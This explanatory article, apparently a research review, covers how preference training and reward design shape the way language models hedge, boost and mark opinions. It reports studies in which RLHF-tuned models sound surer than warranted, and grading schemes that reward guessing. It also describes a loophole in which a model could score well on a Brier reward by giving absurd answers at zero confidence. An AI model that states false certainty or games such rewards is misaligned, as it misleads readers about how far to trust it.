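# How preference training shapes the way language models signal certainty and opinion

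## How models mark certainty and opinion, and how preference training works

In preference training, a stage in making chatbots, developers tune a large language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Each judgement covers a whole answer, so it rewards a mixture of accuracy, length, tone and tidiness. Preference training can change how certain a claim sounds and whether it reads as a fact or as someone's evaluation, both of which matter to a reader deciding what to believe.

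Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether a city's new tram line was worth building, and gets four sentences back.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | Signal in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The line cost €410 million, according to the city's audited accounts." | Well-supported fact | A named source |
| "It has probably cut car traffic in the centre by about a tenth." | Uncertain fact | "probably" |
| "Shopkeepers on the route argue that the roadworks did more harm than good." | Attributed opinion | "Shopkeepers … argue" |
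| "The line was a good investment for the city." | Unmarked evaluation | None |

Only the sentence about the investment answers the question, and it alone has no signal of certainty or opinion. Readers can look up the accounts, but to judge whether the line was a good investment, they first have to decide how much a quicker journey is worth compared with a shop that closed.

A *hedge*, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. A *booster*, such as "certainly" or "undoubtedly", strengthens that commitment. Some papers call these "weakeners" and "strengtheners". An *evidential marker*, such as "according to the 2021 census", shows where a claim comes from and can either weaken or strengthen commitment. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), a study of how such phrases affect language models, classes both "according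 to Wikipedia" and "I heard" as evidential, though few readers would trust them equally. A *plain statement* has none of these markers, but it is not neutral. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants who saw the openings of quiz answers relied on plain ones almost as often as on boosted ones.

An *evaluative statement* judges something good, bad, right or important, and evidence alone cannot settle it. An *opinion marker* is wording that presents a statement as someone's view, such as "in my view" or "critics argue". Markers of certainty and opinion vary independently. "In my view the line was clearly worth it" has both a booster and an opinion marker. "The line was probably a good investment" has a hedge but no opinion marker, and it reads like a forecast that next year's figures will confirm or refute. A model could therefore hedge its factual claims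 perfectly and still present its evaluative statements as facts.

### The two senses of "I think"

The common phrase "I think" can mark either uncertainty or opinion. O'Grady (2017), in *"I think" in political speech*, shows the difference with two examples. "I think Mary was at the party" means much the same as "Mary was probably at the party"; the speaker has some doubt about a fact. But when a politician, challenged about empty commercial buildings, replies "I think they should be converted into the homes that people need", "probably" can't replace "I think" because he is endorsing a proposal rather than expressing doubt.

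Replacing "I think" with "probably" is a usable test of whether the phrase is a hedge or an opinion marker. It is a hedge if the sentence keeps its meaning, and an opinion marker otherwise. The test fails in mixed cases. In "I think the line was worth building", "probably" fits if the speaker is still waiting for the passenger figures, but not if the speaker has the figures and is weighing them. In speech, stress helps distinguish the two uses. O'Grady found that a stressed "think" made a tentative reading more likely, while a stressed "I" pointed to the speaker as the source of the evaluation. A chatbot's written answers lack that cue.

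Speakers often use "I think" to mark an opinion as their own. In *'I THINK'*, Fortanet classified 142 uses of "I think (that)" from lectures and discussion classes at the University of Michigan. Speakers were giving an opinion in 107 of them and expressing uncertainty in 21; the rest were for politeness, vagueness or hesitation. Counting every "I think" as doubt would have misread most of these uses, though the proportions may differ for chatbots.

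Researchers who use automatic methods to measure stance classify "I think" in different ways. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) describes it as both a standard hedge and a frame for personal opinion. The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" as hedges but omits "I think". Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto place it in a class that some linguists count as hedges and others do not. If preference training halved the number of times a model wrote "I think", a researcher could not tell from the total whether the model was claiming more certainty about facts or had stopped presenting evaluations as anyone's view.

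Even when "I think" can only express doubt, it is unclear how much doubt it expresses. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer about an obscure capital city and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on "I think it's" 44% of the time, compared with 16% for "Maybe it's" and 64% for "I believe it's".

### From text prediction to a tuned chatbot

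Most companies keep their training recipes private, so the clearest accounts come from fully open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of a model family led by the Allen Institute for AI. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a family from Swiss public institutions.

Training begins with text prediction. The model reads trillions of tokens, or word pieces (up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3), and learns to predict each next one. The result is a *base model*, which has had no instruction tuning or preference training. The term is less clear-cut than it used to be. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data and step-by-step reasoning into the later part of this stage, so the base model had already seen text that resembles a chatbot's answers.

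Next, in supervised tuning, developers collect prompts with suitable answers and train the model to predict those answers. This teaches it to respond to a request instead of continuing the text. The model is still learning by imitation, so it also copies the manner of the answers.

The next step uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer labelled "chosen" and an answer labelled "rejected". People chose the answers in the original form of the method, but other models often do so in recent open projects. For the static part of their data, Xu and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes answer the same prompts. A large language model then scored each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average was labelled chosen and the one with the lowest was labelled rejected, which gave about 246,000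 pairs. For the Olmo 3 models that reason at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge. They took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. These labels rest on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer, and tuning on such pairs would pass on any difference in hedging between the two models along with the difference in quality.

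Developers can use the pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a *reward model*, which learns from preference judgements to score any answer. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In an "online" variant of DPO, used for the smaller Apertus model, the chatbot writes twelve answers to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair.

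The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this replaces the learned reward model used in RLHF with a fixed rule-based checker. In Olmo 3, the checker for mathematics compares the final answer with a reference solution, and the checker for code runs the program against test cases. This stage still overlaps with preference training. About a fifth of its prompts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models were general chat, which no rule can grade, so Ettinger and colleagues had a language model grade those answers.

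The order of training stages also varies. Olmo 3 uses supervised tuning, then DPO, then training on checkable answers, whereas Apertus 1.5 puts training on checkable answers before DPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers often skip preference tuning for models meant for checkable reasoning and agent work.

### Where the style of certainty can change

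How a model signals certainty can change at each of these stages, so it is hard to attribute the result to any single one. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how models put uncertainty into words, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of hedges and boosters in source text differs by genre. They also counted these markers in four public datasets for supervised tuning. Boosters outnumbered hedges in three of them, although most markers were ambiguous in all but one dataset. Supervised tuning could therefore make a model sound surer than its base model before preference training begins.

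The results of preference training depend a good deal on what the judge is told to look for. Many open datasets are based on *UltraFeedback* (2023), a collection of model-written answers scored by another model. *UltraFeedback* prompted some of the answering models to admit doubt with phrases like "I guess" and "probably". An honesty rubric derived from it appears in both *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024), and it counts an answer without any hedge as confident. The rubric gives 5 to a confident and correct answer, 4 to a correct but unconfident one, 3 to "I don't know", 2 to an unconfident and entirely wrong answer, and 1 to a confident and entirely wrong one.

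On that scale, a confident answer with a 70% chance of being right earns an average of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, while the same answer with a general hedge earns 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. At a 30% chance, the averages fall to 2.2 and 2.6, and "I don't know" scores higher than both with 3. A general hedge never scores higher than both alternatives, because confidence scores best above a 50% chance and "I don't know" scores best below it. A rubric with "uncertainty expression" in its title can therefore still give a model little incentive to say "probably". This calculation doesn't predict how a tuned model will write, since the rubric also allows top marks for answers that say precisely where the doubt lies, and honesty is only one of four scores.

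The honesty score may not carry much separate information. Xu and colleagues, whose rubric follows the version in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), found that their four scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.92, which makes them close to a single measure of general quality. They kept only helpfulness for the online stage. Almost every step of the honesty scale also depends on whether the answer is correct, so the scale gives a judge no basis for scoring an opinion such as "The line was a good investment".

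Training could also change how a model hedges without anyone having judged the hedging itself. Ettinger and colleagues shaped the preference data for their non-reasoning model to encourage concise answers, and hedges add words. A checker that looks only at the final number gives "12" and "perhaps 12" the same reward, so the wording can drift. *What Broke & Why* stresses that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. If a model never writes "in my view" after supervised tuning, later rewards for the phrase will have no effect.

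Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved between training stages, can separate these influences, whereas comparing only a base model with the finished chatbot shows their combined effect. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on factual writing. After DPO, the model made more claims that the evidence supported than it had after supervised tuning, and it also refused more often. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then raised the share of supported claims further. These results measure factuality, and refusal is the closest of them to a signal of doubt, but they show that the model's behaviour changed at each stage.

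### Three things called calibration

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 45% to each of a hundred claims, about 45 of them turn out true. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

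Say a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the 90% group is 42/60, or 70%, a gap of 0.20. Accuracy in the 60% group is 24/40, exactly 60%, so there is no gap. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

A perfect ECE is zero. The score doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had given those 60 answers at 50% confidence, it would also have scored 0.12, but for being underconfident. A model can also score well without helping the reader tell which answers to doubt. This one got 66 of the 100 questions right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had attached "66%" to every answer.

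Studies differ in what they use as "confidence" in the calculation. Some researchers use *token probabilities*, the numbers inside the model that govern which word comes next. If a model assigns 0.9 to option B in a multiple-choice test, its confidence in B is 0.9, whether or not the user sees that number. Others use *verbalised confidence*, which is expressed in the model's answer as a number or in words. Words must first be converted into numbers, and the conversion is rough. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

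*Faithful marking* is agreement between the certainty a model's words convey and the model's own measured confidence. Unlike calibration, it does not depend on whether the answer is true. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) applies the idea to each claim separately, so a model can state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and hedge on his year of birth in the same answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times when a tram line opened and answers 2021 six times. "It opened in 2021" is then unfaithful even if the date is correct, and "Possibly 2021, but I'm not sure" is faithful even if the line opened in 2019.

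These properties can change independently, so a result about one kind of calibration can't be assumed to hold for another. Ulmer and colleagues report earlier work in which RLHF left token probabilities worse calibrated than the base model's but improved the calibration of verbalised percentages. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tried a known remedy for the overconcentrated probabilities of RLHF models: raising the "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more random. Even at the maximum setting, the models still produced more boosters than hedges.

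Preference training could make models more trustworthy in this respect in two ways. It could teach them calibrated uncertainty, so that they use "probably" and "certainly" where the odds warrant it. It could also teach them to mark evaluations as evaluations, so that readers take "The tram line was a good investment" as a view. Researchers have far more evidence on calibrated uncertainty, largely because they can measure it easily with an answer key. No such key exists for the value of a tram line. Anyone studying how models mark opinion must first decide which sentences are evaluations, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them.

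## What the training objectives reward in theory

Preference training and training on checkable answers reward different behaviour, and algebra alone shows some of the consequences for hedges and opinions. The worked examples use made-up rater percentages, so they show the direction and possible size of an effect but do not describe any real model.

### From raters' choices to the tuned model

Most preference training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons. It gives each answer y a single number, the reward r(y). The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

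P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If a share p of raters prefer A, rearranging gives a reward gap of

r(A) − r(B) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

An even split means a gap of zero, and a gap of 1 means that about 73% of raters prefer A.

If training only maximised this reward, the model would settle on one answer to each prompt. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51–49 split among raters, where the model would produce the 51% answer every time. A later review of the theory, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), describes the same outcome as high reward with low diversity.

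Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood after supervised tuning. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from the reference model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, the only kind it scores accurately, and it keeps the answers varied.

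Write ref(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, and π(y) for the tuned model's. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / ref(y)].

To find the best π, define a target distribution

target(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into J gives

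J = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / target(y)].

The last sum is the KL divergence between π and the target. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible tuned model is therefore the target itself, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum.

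For any two answers, Z cancels and leaves a simple rule about odds:

tuned odds of A over B = reference odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The exponent 1/β is then between 10 and 100, so a small preference among raters can become a large difference in a model's behaviour.

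### How a slight dislike of hedges grows

Suppose raters compare two versions of an answer, one with "probably" added, and pick the hedged version 45% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, the odds of hedging shrink by a factor of exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A reference model that hedges 30% of its answers has odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Dividing by 7.4 lowers the odds to 0.058, which is a hedging rate of about 5%.

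The result depends heavily on both numbers. This table shows where a hedging rate of 30% ends up at the optimum.

| Raters who pick the hedged version | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 49% | 29% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% | Almost 100% |

The objective itself does not penalize hedges. If raters slightly preferred them, training on the same objective would fill the model's answers with "probably". The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

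Hedges can still be useful after training makes them rarer. Suppose the reference model gives 3,000 answers, 1,000 wrong and 2,000 right, and hedges 50% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, or 30% overall. If raters dislike hedges equally on right and wrong answers, training divides the odds of hedging by 7.4 in both groups. The rates fall to about 12% for wrong answers and 3% for right ones.

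| | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 500 of 1,000 | 119 of 1,000 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 400 of 2,000 | 65 of 2,000 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 56% | 65% |
| Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | 24% | 31% |

The odds of a hedge are four times as high on a wrong answer as on a right one, both before and after training. After training, a hedged answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than before, so the hedge is a better warning. But the tuned model gives 881 of its 1,000 wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 500 before, and its unhedged answers are less reliable. A researcher who checked only the hedged answers would conclude that the signal had improved and miss the harm to readers who rely on the unhedged ones.

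### When raters disagree about a verdict

The same rule applies to opinions. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write "The tram line was a good investment" and "The tram line was a bad investment", and 60% of raters prefer the first. With β at 0.1, the odds that the tuned model writes the first rather than the second become (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the majority opinion about 98% of the time. For an 80–20 split, Slocum and colleagues calculate 99.9999%.

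Xiao and colleagues prove that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, because the reference model and β also shape the result. The tuned model reproduces a 60–40 split only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both verdicts equally often. If the reference model had instead given the unfavourable verdict nine times out of ten, the tuned model would give the raters' majority verdict about 86% of the time rather than 98%.

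This sharpening is often desirable for facts. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should not repeat it in half of its answers. Following the majority also filters out random errors by raters. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and note that researchers attribute much of it to such errors. But a 60–40 split looks the same in the data whether 40% of raters made a mistake or 40% value shops more than quick journeys.

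Slocum and colleagues propose a training objective that controls the variety of a model's answers separately from its closeness to the reference model. With the right setting, it can restore the 60–40 split, though they got the best results from a compromise between standard training and full proportionality. Even with full proportionality, six readers in ten would read that the line was a good investment and four that it was a bad one, with no sign that people disagree.

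The calculation for hedges applies separately to whether the model adds "in my view". If raters pick the version with the marker 45% of the time, the odds of the model using it also fall by a factor of 7.4. A model could therefore converge on one verdict while keeping the marker, or lose the marker while still varying its verdicts.

### Raters with hidden differences

A model can also give neither verdict and explain that the answer depends on how people weigh journey times against lost business. How well that response scores depends partly on what a reward model learns when raters want different things.

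Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they followed and how carefully they read. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count* if the data cover all pairs of answers evenly. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

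The Borda count does not account for how strongly people feel. In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to the well-off majority but very valuable to low-income students, so including it has the higher average benefit. The reward model still learns to score answers that include it lower, because a comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much.

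The tram question can work the same way. Suppose 60% of raters rank "good investment" first, "it depends" second and "bad investment" third, while the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each rater values their favourite answer at 1, "it depends" at 0.8 and the opposing verdict at 0.

| Answer | Average value to raters | Average chance of beating the other two | Share of tuned answers (β = 0.1, even start) |
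|---|---|---|---|
| "Good investment" | 0.6 | 60% | 93% |
| "It depends" | 0.8 | 50% | 6% |
| "Bad investment" | 0.4 | 40% | 0.4% |

"It depends" has the highest average value and is nobody's last choice, but the tuned model gives it only about 6% of the time. If a fifth of the raters ranked "it depends" first and the rest kept their 60–40 split, it would have the highest Borda count and dominate the tuned model's answers.

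Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Asking raters how much they prefer an answer could help. If raters differ only through random noise that affects every answer alike, however, the reward model does rank answers by average value. Raters may also vote strategically, because under a Borda count someone who wants one verdict to win can gain by voting against its closest rival, whatever they think of that rival.

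To detect hidden context, the same researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested them on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had detected the mixture of criteria without any labels for it. Developers could therefore use a wide range of scores as a sign that an answer divides raters, though it would not show whether they disagree about values, facts or the instructions.

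### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training on checkable answers replaces raters with an answer key, which creates a different incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses the common scheme that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. This holds even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

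"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why a model will always face some questions it can only guess at. A base model can learn spelling from countless examples, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all of that text is true.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains factual errors. Saying "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

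This argument is mainly about how developers choose between models and methods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the score is the training reward. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* explains that a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning in this kind of training. The argument applies less to preference training, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some kinds of false answer.

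Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. Answering is then worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

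Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it averages −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05.

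The 2026 paper also tested four leading models from 2025 with the scoring rule stated in the question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

Threshold penalties teach a model when to answer but not how certain to sound, since an answer scores the same with or without "probably". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later evaluations also cover phrases such as "I would guess".

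### Scores that reward an honest probability

A training objective can reward degrees of certainty only if its score depends on the confidence the model states. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best expected score when the stated confidence c equals the true probability p of being right.

The Brier score is the squared gap between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As a reward, it takes a minus sign. Its expected value is

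−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, the stated probability. The first term is zero when c equals p, the true probability, and negative otherwise, so the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, it earns an average of −0.21 by stating 70%, −0.25 by stating 50% and −0.30 by stating 100%.

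The logarithmic score is ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its expected value is p ln(c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and the slope of that expression with respect to c is

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c) / [c(1 − c)].

The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the maximum is again at c = p. This score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, because the loss for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 100%.

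Some penalties for the gap between confidence and outcome lack this property. If the penalty is the gap itself rather than its square, the expected reward is −p + c(2p − 1), so the best choice for any p above 50% is to claim 100% confidence.

A proper score is not enough on its own, because a model could choose its answer to suit its confidence. With the Brier score, the best expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be right and also for one that is certain to be wrong. A model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and score perfectly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) raises this worry and adds the Brier reward to an ordinary point for correctness. With honest confidence, the expected total is

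p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then stating its true chance.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that adding a Brier score to the point for correctness is safe only if the Brier score has no more weight than that point. Adding the logarithmic score instead is never fully safe. When it has the same weight as the point for correctness, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost zero confidence earns about 0.

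Tan and colleagues also connect these scores to Kalai and colleagues' penalties. In a quiz that draws the threshold t at random, a stated confidence of c can be treated as an instruction to answer whenever t is below c. If low thresholds are more common, in proportion to 1 − t, the average score is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. These equal the combined rewards from the correctness point and the Brier score.

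Neither score works for an evaluative statement, because both need an outcome of 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. "The tram line was a good investment" has no such set, so p is undefined and c has nothing to match.

Developers could use raters' agreement as a substitute, counting the sentence as right whenever a randomly chosen rater agrees with it. The best value of c would then be the share of raters who agree, say 60%. But that number is a forecast about raters, which could support a factual sentence such as "Most people asked thought the line was worth the money". If the model instead wrote "I'm 60% sure the line was a good investment", it would present a disagreement about values as doubt about a fact.

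### How far the assumptions hold

Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. In the first example, if training moved the log-odds only halfway, the hedging rate would fall from 30% to about 14% instead of 5%. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because the target is skewed. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. It is also less dependable for phrases the reference model rarely uses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the reward implied by DPO as poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small.

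The examples also assumed that raters dislike a hedge equally on right and wrong answers. But raters can check some facts, and one who spots an error may prefer the version that includes "probably". Suppose raters catch half of the wrong answers and pick the hedged version 60% of the time for those, but still 45% of the time for all other answers. Across all wrong answers, they then pick the hedged version 52.5% of the time.

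The same raters could improve a model's hedging or suppress it, depending on whether the reward model can distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If it can, it learns a separate reward gap for each. With β at 0.1, hedging then rises from 50% to 73% on wrong answers and falls from 20% to 3% on right ones, making it a much clearer signal of error than it was in the reference model. If the reward model cannot distinguish them, it learns only the overall figure of 47.5%, and hedging falls to 27% on wrong answers and 8% on right ones.

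Reward gaps can vary by subject too. Raters may welcome "probably" in a medical answer but find it irritating in a recipe. Because the formula applies to each prompt separately, training could shift hedges from one subject to another without changing the overall hedging rate.

Fact-checking does not provide this correction for opinions. Raters may prefer an opinion with "in my view" when they disagree with it and without the phrase when they agree. Training would then tend to keep the phrase on unpopular opinions and remove it from popular ones, although both are equally matters of opinion.

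The theory does not predict which way raters lean. *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou and colleagues, partly answers this for hedges, finding that both human raters and a reward model marked them down.

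## What raters and reward models prefer

Zhou and colleagues worked backwards from finished chatbots to the raters. In 2023 they put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. Given only the question, the models used a marker of certainty in about 5% of answers, so most of the prompts asked for a certainty level, step-by-step reasoning or both. With those prompts, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Boosted answers were right more often than hedged ones, 53% of the time compared with 32%, but nearly half of them were still wrong. Guessing would have scored 25%.

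The researchers compared models at different stages of training to find out where the lean towards boosters began. OpenAI's GPT-3 family included a base model, a version after supervised tuning and a version after RLHF. The base and supervised versions produced more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF version produced more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, but the chat models had been through both supervised tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The evidence that preference training in particular caused the reversal therefore comes from one family of three models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between versions. Because most prompts asked for a marker, the results also show which marker a model uses when asked for one, not how often it uses one unprompted.

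### Hedges lose, but boosters do not win

Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?", varying the opening of the reply across 30 common phrases. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means the plain reply would be preferred more than 99% of the time.

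The ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. According to the paper, each reply in the test was only an opening, such as "I think it's", without naming a capital city. A reward model learns from complete answers, so it has little basis for scoring a fragment.

The raters whose judgements trained the reward model showed a far weaker preference. Zhou and colleagues searched the model's four training datasets for hedges and boosters and compared the texts that raters chose with those they rejected. The last column of this table follows from the other two because every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text.

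| Marker | Share of chosen texts with it | Share of rejected texts with it | How often a text with it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Booster | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

With β at 0.1, a 47% win rate would be enough to cut a hedging rate of 30% to about 12%, even though it is close to an even split. In direct comparisons between types of text, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones.

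Raters preferred plain statements to statements with either kind of marker, and they preferred boosters to hedges. Training on these preferences can make a chatbot sound surer by removing "probably", without adding "certainly", because readers rely on plain statements almost as much as on boosted ones. The preferences may also explain the boosters in the RLHF models' answers. A model that has to state how certain it is must use a hedge or a booster, and raters penalize boosters less.

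But the chosen and rejected texts differed in many ways besides their markers. Hedged answers were less accurate than boosted ones in the test of nine chatbots. If the same is true in the training data, raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong rather than because they were hedged.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

That explanation requires raters to notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters do, and whether tone affects it. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and included a baseline with no such instruction. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for errors, after being told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.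 To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully marked 300 of the examples themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, about a fifth for baseline answers and less than a tenth for assertive answers. The pattern was the same for inconsistency, meaning that an answer misstated something in the request. Crowdworkers marked it in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers in 19.3%.

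In the theory's hopeful case, raters catch half of the wrong answers and so train the reward model to favor hedging on them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers came close to that rate only when the answer already sounded unsure. They missed the most errors in assertive answers, where a hedge would have been most useful.

A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues caution that good answers may simply seem more assertive to people. In an earlier part of the study, they found that refusing a reasonable request lowered quality ratings more than any other error, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

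The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of the main comparison. Some of the remaining answers were still evasive. When one model, Command 52B, was given the cautious instruction and asked for a sloe gin recipe, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A low rating for that answer would reflect the wrong recipe as well as the doubt.

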